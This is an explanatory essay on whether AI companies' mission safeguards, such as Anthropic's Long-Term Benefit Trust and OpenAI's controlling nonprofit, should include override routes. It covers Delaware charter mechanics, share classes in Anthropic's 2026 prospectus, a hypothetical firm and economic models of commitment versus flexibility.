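# Whether Mission Safeguards at AI Companies Should Include Override Routes

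## What mission safeguards are and how they can be overridden

A mission safeguard is a rule or body meant to keep a company to its public mission when that mission conflicts with profit. Two leading AI developers have one. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect four of the seven directors. This was still the arrangement when the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the whole board of the business. The people who run a mission safeguard, whether trustees or nonprofit directors, are its guardians.

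An override route, or escape valve, is any planned way to amend, suspend or end a mission safeguard, or to remove its guardians. Such a route exists when somebody has a recognised power, under the company's founding documents or the law behind them, to set the safeguard aside. A chief executive who ignores the trustees has broken the safeguard, and investors who threaten to withhold money have put pressure on it, but neither has used an override route.

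### Why a company would put anyone above its investors

Stockholders in an ordinary corporation elect and remove the directors, and often pay them in shares. Only stockholders can sue the directors. In the post announcing its trust, Anthropic concluded that all of these powers push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. For most businesses this does limited harm, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for decent terms. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot bargain. Economists call the costs and benefits that fall on such bystanders, such as factory smoke, externalities.

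Anthropic argues that AI may produce externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to large-scale economic disruption, and that the laws that restrain other hazardous industries do not yet adequately cover AI. It therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to someone besides the stockholders. It expected the trustees to matter in rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to examine a new model for catastrophic risks when skipping the examination would let the company reach the market first. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and mission mostly support each other. A company raising money has an incentive to take that view, though the view may still be correct.

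OpenAI got its guardians differently. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019, so the nonprofit was there before the investors. For that reason, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), treats OpenAI's structure as inherited and Anthropic's as chosen.

Fried and Reiter also say that any such structure assumes a handful of people who answer only to themselves can stand in for society. They doubt this because the benefit of humanity is open-ended in a way that profit is not, and nobody can write a bonus scheme that rewards guardians for serving it well. Guardians may give in to investors and do too little, or they may do too much and hurt both the investors and the mission. How often either happens is hard to know, because Fried and Reiter could find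 only three companies whose guardians can overrule investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. A foundation also controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, but the foundation's mission is close to what investors want, and the clothing company Patagonia has no outside investors to overrule.

### The legal parts

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies most of the vocabulary.

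A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group. The form protects directors who want to spend money on the mission, but it gives directors little incentive to do so. Anthropic points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. If stockholders lose interest in the mission, they can elect directors who will give it less weight.

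A *purpose trust* holds property for an aim rather than for named beneficiaries. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, but Delaware law still accepts it as valid, and under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a person appointed by the trust's terms may enforce it. According to the Oregon State Bar (2025), business owners like purpose trusts because the people who make the decisions do not gain directly from higher profits, so they can consider employees, customers and the long run. The weakness is enforcement, because someone must be willing to sue trustees who neglect the purpose, and that person has interests too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, reports that this power belongs to the company and certain long-standing groups of its stockholders,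 who are the parties the trustees are there to restrain.

A *controlling nonprofit* does a similar job. A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners who could take its surplus as profit, and it can still control a business. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. In practice, unlike a purpose trust, a controlling nonprofit draws the attention of public officials. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its present structure.

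A *special class of stock* connects trustees to a company. A company's charter (the founding document it files with the state, formally called a certificate of incorporation) can divide its stock into classes with different rights to money and votes. Anthropic's trustees hold a single Class T share. It elects a majority of the board, carries no economic rights and generally has no vote on anything else, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trustees can therefore replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

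A trust-based safeguard depends on two documents, the trust agreement and the company's charter, and one is easier to change than the other. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), the purpose of a purpose trust can be changed only in a few narrow circumstances, such as when it becomes unlawful. But the trustees' power over the company comes from the share, whose rights are set out in the charter. If stockholders could remove those rights, the trustees would have no means of pursuing the trust's purpose, even if that purpose stayed the same.

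### How a charter changes, and what a supermajority adds

A Delaware company can amend its charter through the procedure in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, then gives notice and puts the amendment to a meeting of stockholders. For most amendments, holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve, after which the company files a certificate with the state. Because the majority is of all outstanding voting stock, shares that nobody votes in effect count as votes against. If holders of 70% of the stock vote, supporters need just over 50% of the total stock, or about 71% of the votes cast.

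A class of stock also gets a separate vote if the amendment would harm a special right that belongs to the class itself. Holders of non-voting Class A shares in Fox Corporation, the broadcaster, claimed a class vote on an amendment that shielded officers from some damages claims, but the Delaware courts found that the amendment affected no special right of Class A. The power to elect particular directors is much more clearly a special right. If trustees held the only share in a class with that power, they alone would decide the class vote on an amendment that would harm it.

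Open Casebook explains that the board, not the stockholders, must start an amendment, and that neither the board nor a majority of the stockholders can force one on the other. Where the guardians elect most of the directors, they can replace directors who propose an unwelcome amendment, and if one reaches the stockholders, the guardians can vote it down as a class. Investors therefore cannot get around the guardians by ordinary amendment. Founders who want to allow an override have to write one in, for instance as a condition under which the special share loses its rights.

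An override usually requires a supermajority, meaning a set share of votes above one half, such as 75% or 85%. How much protection this adds depends on who owns the stock. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti, a Delaware judge, describes a company whose chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. The chief executive needed roughly one in fifty of the remaining votes for a simple majority, but would need more than a third of them to reach the two thirds that the company's charter required for amendments. A high threshold also lets a minority block an override. If an override needs 85% of the votes, any group with more than 15% can stop it, including the founders if they hold that much.

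Under Delaware law, a supermajority clause can be altered or repealed only by the same supermajority it requires, so a simple majority cannot get around the clause by repealing it first.

Fried and Reiter use the term "kill switch" for a route that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the guardians' power without the guardians' consent. Anthropic has one but prefers the term "failsafe". Fried and Reiter call guardians partly insulated if investors can remove them in this way, and fully insulated if investors cannot remove them, as at OpenAI.

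### Four kinds of override

A kill switch is a drastic override route, and there are milder ones. Larkfield is a hypothetical PBC that sells AI models. Its charter forbids it to sell a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for ninety days. Three trustees hold a special share that lets them elect most of the directors and veto any release that breaks this rule. Larkfield's new model has had thirty days of tests, and a rival is about to launch. The stockholders want to sell now, but the trustees insist on the full ninety days. In this example, the charter gives the stockholders all four kinds of override.

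| Kind of override | What the stockholders do | What survives afterwards | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a guardian | Dismiss the trustee who leads the opposition | The ninety-day rule, the veto and the trustee's empty seat | A successor who is just as firm |
| Waiving the rule once | Let this model out after thirty days | The rule for every later model, and all three trustees | Nothing |
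| Amending the rule | Change ninety days to thirty in the charter | The trustees and their veto, over a weaker rule | Another amendment |
| Ending the safeguard | Cancel the special share, and the rule with it | Larkfield's status as a PBC, so its directors must still weigh the public interest | A new safeguard, which both the board and the stockholders would have to want |

The model goes on sale early in at least three of these cases, and perhaps in all four, so they are hard to tell apart by launch date alone. They differ more clearly when the next model is ready. After a waiver, the stockholders have to ask again. After an amendment, they don't, but trustees can still object if the tests last less than thirty days. Once the safeguard has ended, nobody outside the stockholders' control has standing to object.

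These kinds of override can overlap in practice. If Larkfield's stockholders waive the rule for four models in a row, they have in effect amended it, though its text is unchanged. The effect of removing a trustee depends heavily on who picks the successor. If the two remaining trustees do, the removal does little more than warn them. If the stockholders do, they can replace all three trustees with friends and end the safeguard in all but name. A single route can also combine kinds of override. Stockholders who used Anthropic's kill switch could both terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to the summary of Fried and Reiter's paper in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

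### Five features of any override route

Judging a design requires knowing what kind of override it has, who holds the override, what triggers it, what vote it needs, how long it takes, and who learns of it.

The holder of an override power might be the stockholders, the founders, the guardians themselves, or someone outside the company, such as a court. The trigger might be simply the holder's wish, or a defined event such as a court's finding that a trustee has breached a duty. How much a defined trigger constrains the holder depends largely on the independence of whoever decides that the event has occurred. The terms of the vote include the threshold, which shares count towards it, and whether the threshold changes over time. At Anthropic, the required supermajority rises as the trustees gain power over the board.

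The time between the first formal step and the moment the override takes effect can matter more than the vote. Larkfield's stockholders could use a 75% vote to beat their rival to market if the process took a weekend, but not if it took a year. The guardians may learn of an override beforehand or only afterwards, and the public may never learn of it. The public may not even know the details of the override route. As late as May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that the full terms of Anthropic's kill switch were not public.

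Ordinary charter amendment is a useful baseline for comparing override routes. The board and the stockholders can jointly amend the charter for any reason. The amendment needs the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock at a meeting, and every stockholder entitled to vote must be notified of the meeting and the proposed change in advance.

### The dispute

Making a safeguard impossible to change may lock in a mistake, but allowing changes may mean that it doesn't bind when it is needed. Anthropic expressed both worries in its account of its trust, writing that the structure had to be "resilient to end runs" but that "it is also rare to get something like this right on the first try." According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 provided for the possible end of the trustees' special share in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if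 circumstances change". Both worries are reasonable, but the usual remedy for one makes the other worse. A power that lets honest people correct an error also lets self-interested people remove an obstacle, and the same people may do both at different times.

There are three positions on whether a mission safeguard should include an override. The first is to include one, so that somebody can always correct the safeguard or its guardians. The second is to have no override, so that nobody can set the guardians aside, however good the reason looks at the time. The third is to allow an override under conditions: the consent of someone outside the company, a delay before it takes effect, a duty to disclose its use, or a sunset, which is a date or event at which a power ends unless someone renews it.

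## The override routes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has had an override route since 2023, but the route's terms have changed, and outside readers disagree about which document contains it. They could read the company's charter, which is on file in Delaware, but Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement in early October 2026, so they had to rely partly on inference. At OpenAI, investors have no way to end the nonprofit's control.

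### Anthropic's failsafe in 2023

When Anthropic set up its trust, the trustees did not yet control the board. They could elect one director out of five. They were to gain a second seat and then a third, which would give them a majority, as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the arrangement, described three ways to change the trust or its powers:

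- The trustees and the stockholders agree on the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree on the change. This route closed once the trustees could elect a majority of the board, presumably because they would then have had influence on both sides of the bargain.
- A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees.

The trustees can block the first two of these override routes but not the third, the failsafe or kill switch. Morley and colleagues wrote that the supermajority required to use it would grow over time, partly because there would be more experience with the trust and partly because more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment. Anthropic therefore made the failsafe easiest to use while the trust was new and the company's models were comparatively weak.

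The 2023 terms also contained milder checks on the trustees, though none lets investors dismiss one. Each trustee serves a one-year term, and the sitting trustees choose who serves next, so they can drop a colleague by not reappointing them. Before appointing anyone, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The company can also withhold some information from the trustees, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

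### The thresholds in the charter

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Morley and colleagues specify the size of the supermajority. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) gives numbers from the charter, which Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. To change the charter's provisions on the trust, stockholders had to meet its "Transfer Approval Threshold". They could do so in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trustees were due to gain their majority.

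| Way to meet the threshold | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of the general voting power | 85% of the general voting power |

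Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, and Series A is the preferred stock sold in one early investment round. The trustees' Class T stock did not count towards the combined vote.

Separate votes can take fewer shares than one might expect from the word "supermajority". Take a hypothetical company with 1,000 votes, of which the founders hold 300, the Series A investors 100, the other preferred investors 400, and everyone else 200. Before November 2025, the separate votes would have required bare majorities of the first three groups, or 403 votes in total. Under the later terms, the same route would take 575 votes, while the combined vote would take 850. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the real strength of the thresholds depends on who owns each kind of stock. He thought it would be misleading for Anthropic to describe these terms publicly as requiring large supermajorities, and he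 wondered whether it had the trust agreement in mind instead.

The charter also required the approval of at least 75% of the directors, which means four on a board of five. Once the trustees had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support the change, and the trustees could replace directors who seemed likely to do so. Stockholders would therefore have struggled to use this route against the trustees, however many votes they had.

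Under the 2024 charter, Anthropic also had to give the trustees five calendar days' notice before one kind of deal that could weaken them, a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he said he did not know how much that would burden the company. He also warned that he lacked the legal background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

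### Where the failsafe is written

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026, as it prepared to list its shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the amended charter had no provision that would let other stockholders override the trust. The charter did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, which would end the trustees' special power, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. The post concluded that the means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust's own documents.

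Stein-Perlman found a stockholder vote that seemed able to change the trustees' powers, while loops found none. Two other clauses of the 2024 charter, which Stein-Perlman mentioned in a footnote, bring these readings closer together. Under these clauses, the Class T stock lasts until the trust itself decides to convert it, and Anthropic cannot disempower the stock's holder while the stock exists. He said that this reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood something, and left it aside, but loops described much the same conversion clause two years later. If these clauses prevail, the 75% and 85% votes were never enough on their own and were a further condition on changes that the trustees had already accepted.

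This explanation fits both readings of the charter, but it is hard to reconcile with the account by Morley and colleagues, who should know the terms as Anthropic's lawyers. They wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment routes, including the one that bypasses the trustees. Anthropic may have rewritten the charter after 2023. Or the failsafe may work in two steps. A supermajority of stockholders would first change the trust agreement, for example by instructing the trustees to give up their stock. The trust, under its new terms, would then give the consent that the charter requires.

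The two-step account seems more likely. Fried and Reiter still described a working kill switch in May 2026, and loops also presumed that some large majority of stockholders could dissolve the trust. But only the text of the trust agreement would settle the matter, and in October 2026 loops thought Anthropic might publish it as part of the listing.

The charter refers to a second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement. From these references, loops inferred that the trust is a party to the agreement, and suggested that it might bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, somebody could influence the trustees' choices without using an override. This is a guess about a document that nobody outside the company has described in detail, so it deserves less weight than the charter clauses.

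The company and some long-standing stockholders hold a separate power to enforce the trust, which means asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms. A stockholder could use this power against trustees who break the terms, but it would not by itself let the stockholder change them. Stein-Perlman worried in 2024 that stockholders might use the enforcement power to subvert the trust, though he said he did not really know what the power meant.

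### Whether the trustees can veto a new mission

An override could also leave the trustees in place and change the mission they are supposed to protect, and their formal protection against this looks weaker. In Stein-Perlman's summary, the special threshold and the 75% board vote applied to the section on Class T stock and the article on amendments, but he did not list the article that states Anthropic's public benefit. The trustees may therefore have had no express veto over a change to that article, unless another protection attached to their stock covered it.

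The trustees would still have had a good deal of practical control, because the board has to propose any charter amendment and they were about to choose most of its members. This protection depends on the trustees noticing the proposal and acting in time, whereas an express veto would stop the amendment even if the directors had already voted for it.

The wording has barely changed so far. Morley and colleagues quoted it in 2023 as a commitment to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), the charter of May 2026 had the same text apart from a hyphen.

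### The share classes in the 2026 prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and give investors a prospectus. Anthropic filed its registration publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The structure that investors saw differed from Anthropic's first draft. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the company's seven drafts, reports that the first had no special share for the founders and that a later draft added one.

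Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
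| F | Founder LLC, the company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer can gain votes that a business partner lacked. This conversion does not dilute the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Class F keeps its 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

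The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their stake in the company. Based on the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September 2026, some as options. That was very roughly an eighth of the company at the time of the offering. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and brought in many new stockholders, but all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote.

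Each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other voters. For example, three founders might support a proposal while three oppose it and one abstains. If the Class A votes then split 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes.

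### Who elects the directors now

Before the listing, three groups could fill the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The trustees could fill the other four seats, but by loops's count only three were occupied in early October, because the trustees had not replaced Jay Kreps after he resigned in May.

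That vacancy left six directors in office. The trustees had chosen half of them, and the chief executive could break a tie in most circumstances. For several months, the trustees therefore lacked the majority they had a right to. Nobody had overridden them, and they could have restored the majority by making an appointment.

Under the prospectus, the trustees keep their power over a majority of the board seats, and Class F votes on the rest. Popular AI concludes that the trust and Founder LLC can together elect every director. Investors lose influence under this arrangement, since the preferred stockholders used to fill one seat themselves. Public stockholders can vote for the remaining directors, but they can't normally outvote the founders.

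Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent oversight, including an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trustees still decide who fills the Class T seats, so the exemption matters more for the other directors.

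### What ends Class F and Class T

Class F has no expiry date, according to Legal 500, but The Standard reports that it disappears after most of the co-founders have gone. The founders' control could therefore last for decades, or end much sooner if several of them left.

Once Class F has ended, the board's directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly used this structure, called a staggered board, to slow hostile takeovers. Investors who wanted new people in the seats open to them would have to win elections in different years. Even then, they could not fill the trustees' seats unless Class T also ended or changed hands.

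Anthropic has also provided for that possibility. Its stated aim of preserving "long-term flexibility" covers the end of Class T, and The Standard also describes someone with no commitment to the mission acquiring the share. Even then, the directors would have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit.

These provisions would remain in force without the trustees, but they leave directors wide discretion. CNA notes that the law protects directors from liability if they make an informed, disinterested decision that considers all the interests a PBC must balance. Stockholders can sue over a failure to pursue the public benefit if, individually or as a group, they own at least 2% of the stock or stock worth $2 million. But if none of these stockholders wanted to defend the mission in court after Class T ended, no trustee would be left to replace directors who neglected the mission.

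### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trustees

On one reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but only by changing or ending the Class T share. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, but generally only the trust can elect or remove the Class T directors. If the trustees chose a director who kept blocking new models, the founders could vote against that director's proposals at a stockholder meeting but could not remove the director.

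Class E holders vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. If these include the rules that protect Class T, an override would need the employees' support as well as the founders'. That would be harder to get than the founders' support alone, though both groups work closely with management and have a financial interest in the company.

This override would also be quite different from the one Anthropic described in 2023. Morley and colleagues presented the failsafe as a protection for stockholders' interests, and investors could then hope to supply many of the necessary votes. Since the listing, outside investors cannot carry a general stockholder vote, including one to remove the trustees, unless Founder LLC joins them or the founders deadlock. Others may still need outside investors' consent as a group.

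In May 2026, before the press reported on the founder share, Fried and Reiter described Anthropic's guardians as partly insulated. That description may now need qualifying. A guardian whom founders and employees can remove is not fully insulated, but the threat no longer comes mainly from outside investors. Trustees who want to keep their power would have reason to worry about their standing inside the company, perhaps more than about the share price.

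### OpenAI's guardians

OpenAI's investors have no comparable route. To end the OpenAI Foundation's power over the board by amending the charter, they would need a proposal from directors chosen by the Foundation. A power to remove some of the directors would not be enough by itself, because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

CNA reports that the 28 October 2025 version of OpenAI's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance several interests even on those questions. Suppose each company has a model ready to sell, and its researchers ask for another month of tests. Anthropic's directors could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the stockholders' loss if they treated the decision as a question of safety.

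That last condition could matter a lot, because a launch is both a commercial and a safety decision, and directors who wanted to consider profit might prefer to describe it as commercial. Doing so might have some of the same effects as a waiver, though it would not be an override route, because nobody has a recognised power to suspend the rule. Outsiders might also find it harder to see than a formal amendment.

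OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025. Fried and Reiter say that its origins as a nonprofit supervised by Delaware and California made this difficult. Anthropic's founders could write a kill switch into a new structure, whereas OpenAI had to deal with guardians who were already in charge and state officials who had an interest in keeping them.

OpenAI's structure can still be changed, because the Foundation could agree to weaken the safeguard or appoint directors who take the mission less seriously.

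The table compares the published terms on the five features of an override route. The column for Anthropic in 2026 is based on the interpretation that founders and employees can act together.

| Feature | Anthropic, 2023–24 terms | Anthropic, 2026 prospectus | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | A supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees | The Foundation, with the board it appoints; investors have no kill switch |
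| Trigger | The holders' wish | Anthropic's stated reason for flexibility is a change in circumstances | The Foundation's willingness to accept a change |
| Vote | For the trust's charter provisions, 75% of the general vote, rising to 85%, or separate votes by three groups; also 75% of directors | Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the general vote; employees vote on specified protections | For a charter amendment, at least a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting stock |
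| Time | Morley and colleagues describe no waiting period | After Class F ends, staggered terms slow changes among directors | The Foundation can replace directors at any time; a charter amendment also takes a stockholder vote |
| Who learns of it | Charter amendments go on file in Delaware, but the trust need not publish changes to its agreement | Stockholders receive notice of a charter vote, and the amendment goes on file | Stockholders receive notice of a charter vote, and the amendment goes on file |

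## The case for an override when circumstances change

Founders write a mission safeguard before they know which situations it will have to handle. If nobody can change it, it will sometimes require the opposite of what the founders wanted, even when people notice the problem.

Larkfield's rule requires ninety days of outside tests before a new model can go on sale. Suppose criminals discover that a Larkfield model already on sale will help them break into hospital computers. Larkfield cannot simply withdraw it, because customers run copies on their own machines. Its engineers fix the flaw within a week, but the fix is a new model, so the rule keeps it off the market for ninety days while the dangerous model stays in use. The founders wanted to protect the public from untested models and did not foresee that a tested model might be more dangerous than its untested replacement.

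More careful drafting might have covered this case, but it would have missed others. Halac and Yared, who study rules that limit government spending, likewise argue that constitutions cannot spell out a response to every shock, so it may be best to leave some discretion. The founders of AI companies have even less experience to draw on than the people who write constitutions. Morley and colleagues called Anthropic's trust "a kind of modest experiment" and said that its novelty was the reason for including ways to amend it.

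Anthropic's early assumptions about its growth soon became outdated. According to Fried and Reiter, its charter made $6 billion in fundraising a milestone at which the trustees would gain their majority on the board. In February 2026, the company announced that it had raised $30 billion in a single round. This misjudgement did no harm because it could only bring the trustees' majority forward, but a misjudgement about what makes a model dangerous could be much worse.

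The argument supports having some override, but it doesn't settle who should hold it. Larkfield's founders could let the trustees waive the rule, and in the hospital case the trustees would presumably do so. Justifying an override that works against the trustees' wishes also requires assuming that they might get such a case wrong.

### Rules that can be broken at a cost

Economists have long studied a similar problem in central banking. Governments are always tempted to stimulate the economy with a little extra inflation. People come to expect this, so the country gets the inflation without much of the benefit. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But such a banker responds badly to shocks to the country's output, a drawback Lohmann (1992) examined in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*.

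Lohmann's solution is to let the government dismiss the banker, but only if it accepts a penalty. The government won't accept the penalty over an ordinary disagreement, so the banker can usually be strict. In an extreme shock, the government would accept it, and the banker knows this and gives way. The government then gets the response it wants without dismissing anyone.

Mission guardians have a similar role, since founders want them to care more about the mission than investors do. An override with a penalty for using it could let guardians be strict about ordinary launches and give them a reason to compromise in an emergency.

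*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies similar reasoning to trade treaties. Almost all of these treaties contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend its concessions without violating or ending the agreement. In the paper's model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause and then set their trade barriers in each period. Political pressure to protect a domestic industry may jump unexpectedly in any period, for example because prices fall or a new technology appears. A government under unusual pressure can raise its barriers for a while, accept the penalty and then return to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because it may want the same relief later.

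If the penalty for using the clause is too low, governments use it all the time and the treaty achieves little. If it is too high, a government that suffers a severe shock abandons the treaty altogether. Rosendorff and Milner found that with a moderate penalty, cooperation is deeper and lasts longer than it would without the clause. The clause also makes a treaty easier to conclude, because governments have less reason to fight over terms they can later escape. By the same logic, founders might accept a stricter safeguard if it included an override.

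Trade law also shows that countries can bypass a burdensome escape clause when they have an easier alternative. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. It could avoid compensating them by accusing them of unfair trade instead, such as selling at unfairly low prices. Rosendorff and Milner cite other economists who regard the laws on such complaints as "a poor man's" escape clause. A burdensome override at an AI company could have the same weakness, because directors who can relabel a safety decision as commercial have no reason to seek a formal waiver.

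### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield's stockholders can waive the ninety-day rule for one model at a loss of 5, with gains and losses measured in the same unit. The loss might come from legal fees, lost customers and public criticism. Fried and Reiter think fear of criticism might stop investors from using Anthropic's kill switch even against trustees they strongly opposed.

Releasing the hospital fix early is a justified change, worth 10. Releasing an ordinary model early to improve the quarter's sales is a self-serving change that is worth 4 to its backers and sets the mission back by 10. The stockholders will pay 5 to gain 10 but not to gain 4, so the override allows the justified change and blocks the self-serving one.

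| Arrangement | Justified change | Self-serving change | Total if each comes up once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | Does not happen: 0 | Does not happen: 0 | 0 |
| Free override | Happens: +10 | Happens: 4 − 10 = −6 | +4 |
| Override costing 5 | Happens: 10 − 5 = +5 | Does not happen: 0 | +5 |

The costly override does best here, but it beats the free one by only 1 because it also reduces the gain from the justified change. If *p* is the share of proposals that are justified, the average result is 16*p* − 6 with a free override and 5*p* with a costly one. The free override is better when *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%. The costly one is better than no override as long as some proposals are justified.

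If the stockholders pay the 5 as compensation to the people the early release puts at risk, much as a country compensates exporters, the money isn't lost. The justified change then brings the full 10, and the costly override never does worse than the free one.

These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- The cost lies between 4 and 10. Founders who cannot foresee which rule will matter must still estimate, years ahead, how much somebody will gain by breaking it.
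- The people who hold the override receive the benefit of a justified change. If the hospital fix is worth 10 to the public but only 3 to the stockholders, they won't pay 5 for it.
- The people who decide also bear the cost. Executives who can charge the legal fees to the company have less reason to hold back.
- The gain from a self-serving change stays below 5. Under race pressure it could rise above that, and the override would then admit both changes.

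The harm to the mission has no effect on the stockholders' choice. They would turn down the self-serving release for the same reason whether it harmed the mission by 1 or by 1,000. A cost filters proposals by how much their backers want them, and that is a good guide to merit only if the people with the best reasons also have the most to gain.

This is less of a problem in trade. Rosendorff and Milner designed their clause to give way when political pressure is intense, because otherwise the treaty would end. Guardians at an AI company are meant to resist such pressure. A country can also lower a tariff again in the next period, but a company may be unable to undo the harm from a model it has released. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as the SALT treaties on nuclear weapons, had no escape clause of this kind. They expect fewer such clauses where uncertainty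 about domestic pressure matters less. The risk of irreversible harm could be another reason to leave them out.

### When outsiders cannot check the reason

A company that asks for an exception usually knows more about its reasons than outsiders do. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this problem through a person saving for the future. She knows that she will be tempted to overspend, but also that she may have a real need for the money, which nobody else will be able to verify. They asked how much choice she should leave herself.

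When she plans ahead, she values spending *c* in the first period and saving *k* for later at θU(*c*) + W(*k*). U measures her satisfaction from the spending, W measures her satisfaction from the savings, and θ is the strength of her need in the first period. When that period arrives, she acts on θU(*c*) + βW(*k*) instead. If β is less than 1, she gives the future less weight than she had planned to, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend.

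Suppose her need can take only two values, low and high. Amador and colleagues found that if β is no greater than the low value divided by the high one, she should leave herself no choice. With needs of 0.8 and 1.2, the threshold is two thirds. If she gives the future half its proper weight (β = 0.5), she should fix her savings in advance, even though she will sometimes have a real need to spend more. If she gives it nine tenths (β = 0.9), some choice is worth having. Flexibility is therefore most valuable when real needs vary widely and temptation is mild.

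When her need can take many values, the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. Under certain conditions the plan needs no other rule, and she can choose freely as long as she saves that minimum. She then saves exactly the minimum whenever her need is above a certain level. If the plan let her save less when her need was greatest, she would spend more than any real need could justify. Amador and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply to governments that want to spend more than their citizens would like, a situation closer to that of a company and its guardians.

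This advice seems to contradict Lohmann's. Her central banker is strict in ordinary times and gives way in extreme ones, while the saver has freedom over small amounts and none over large ones. They differ because Lohmann's government can tell when a shock is extreme, but only the saver can observe the saver's need.

An AI company could be in either position. Larkfield can show anyone the evidence of the hospital break-ins. But if it says that a new model is safe enough after thirty days of tests, it is asking others to trust its judgement. For claims of that sort, the savings model supports a small allowance with a firm limit. For instance, Larkfield might be allowed to shorten any test by up to ten days.

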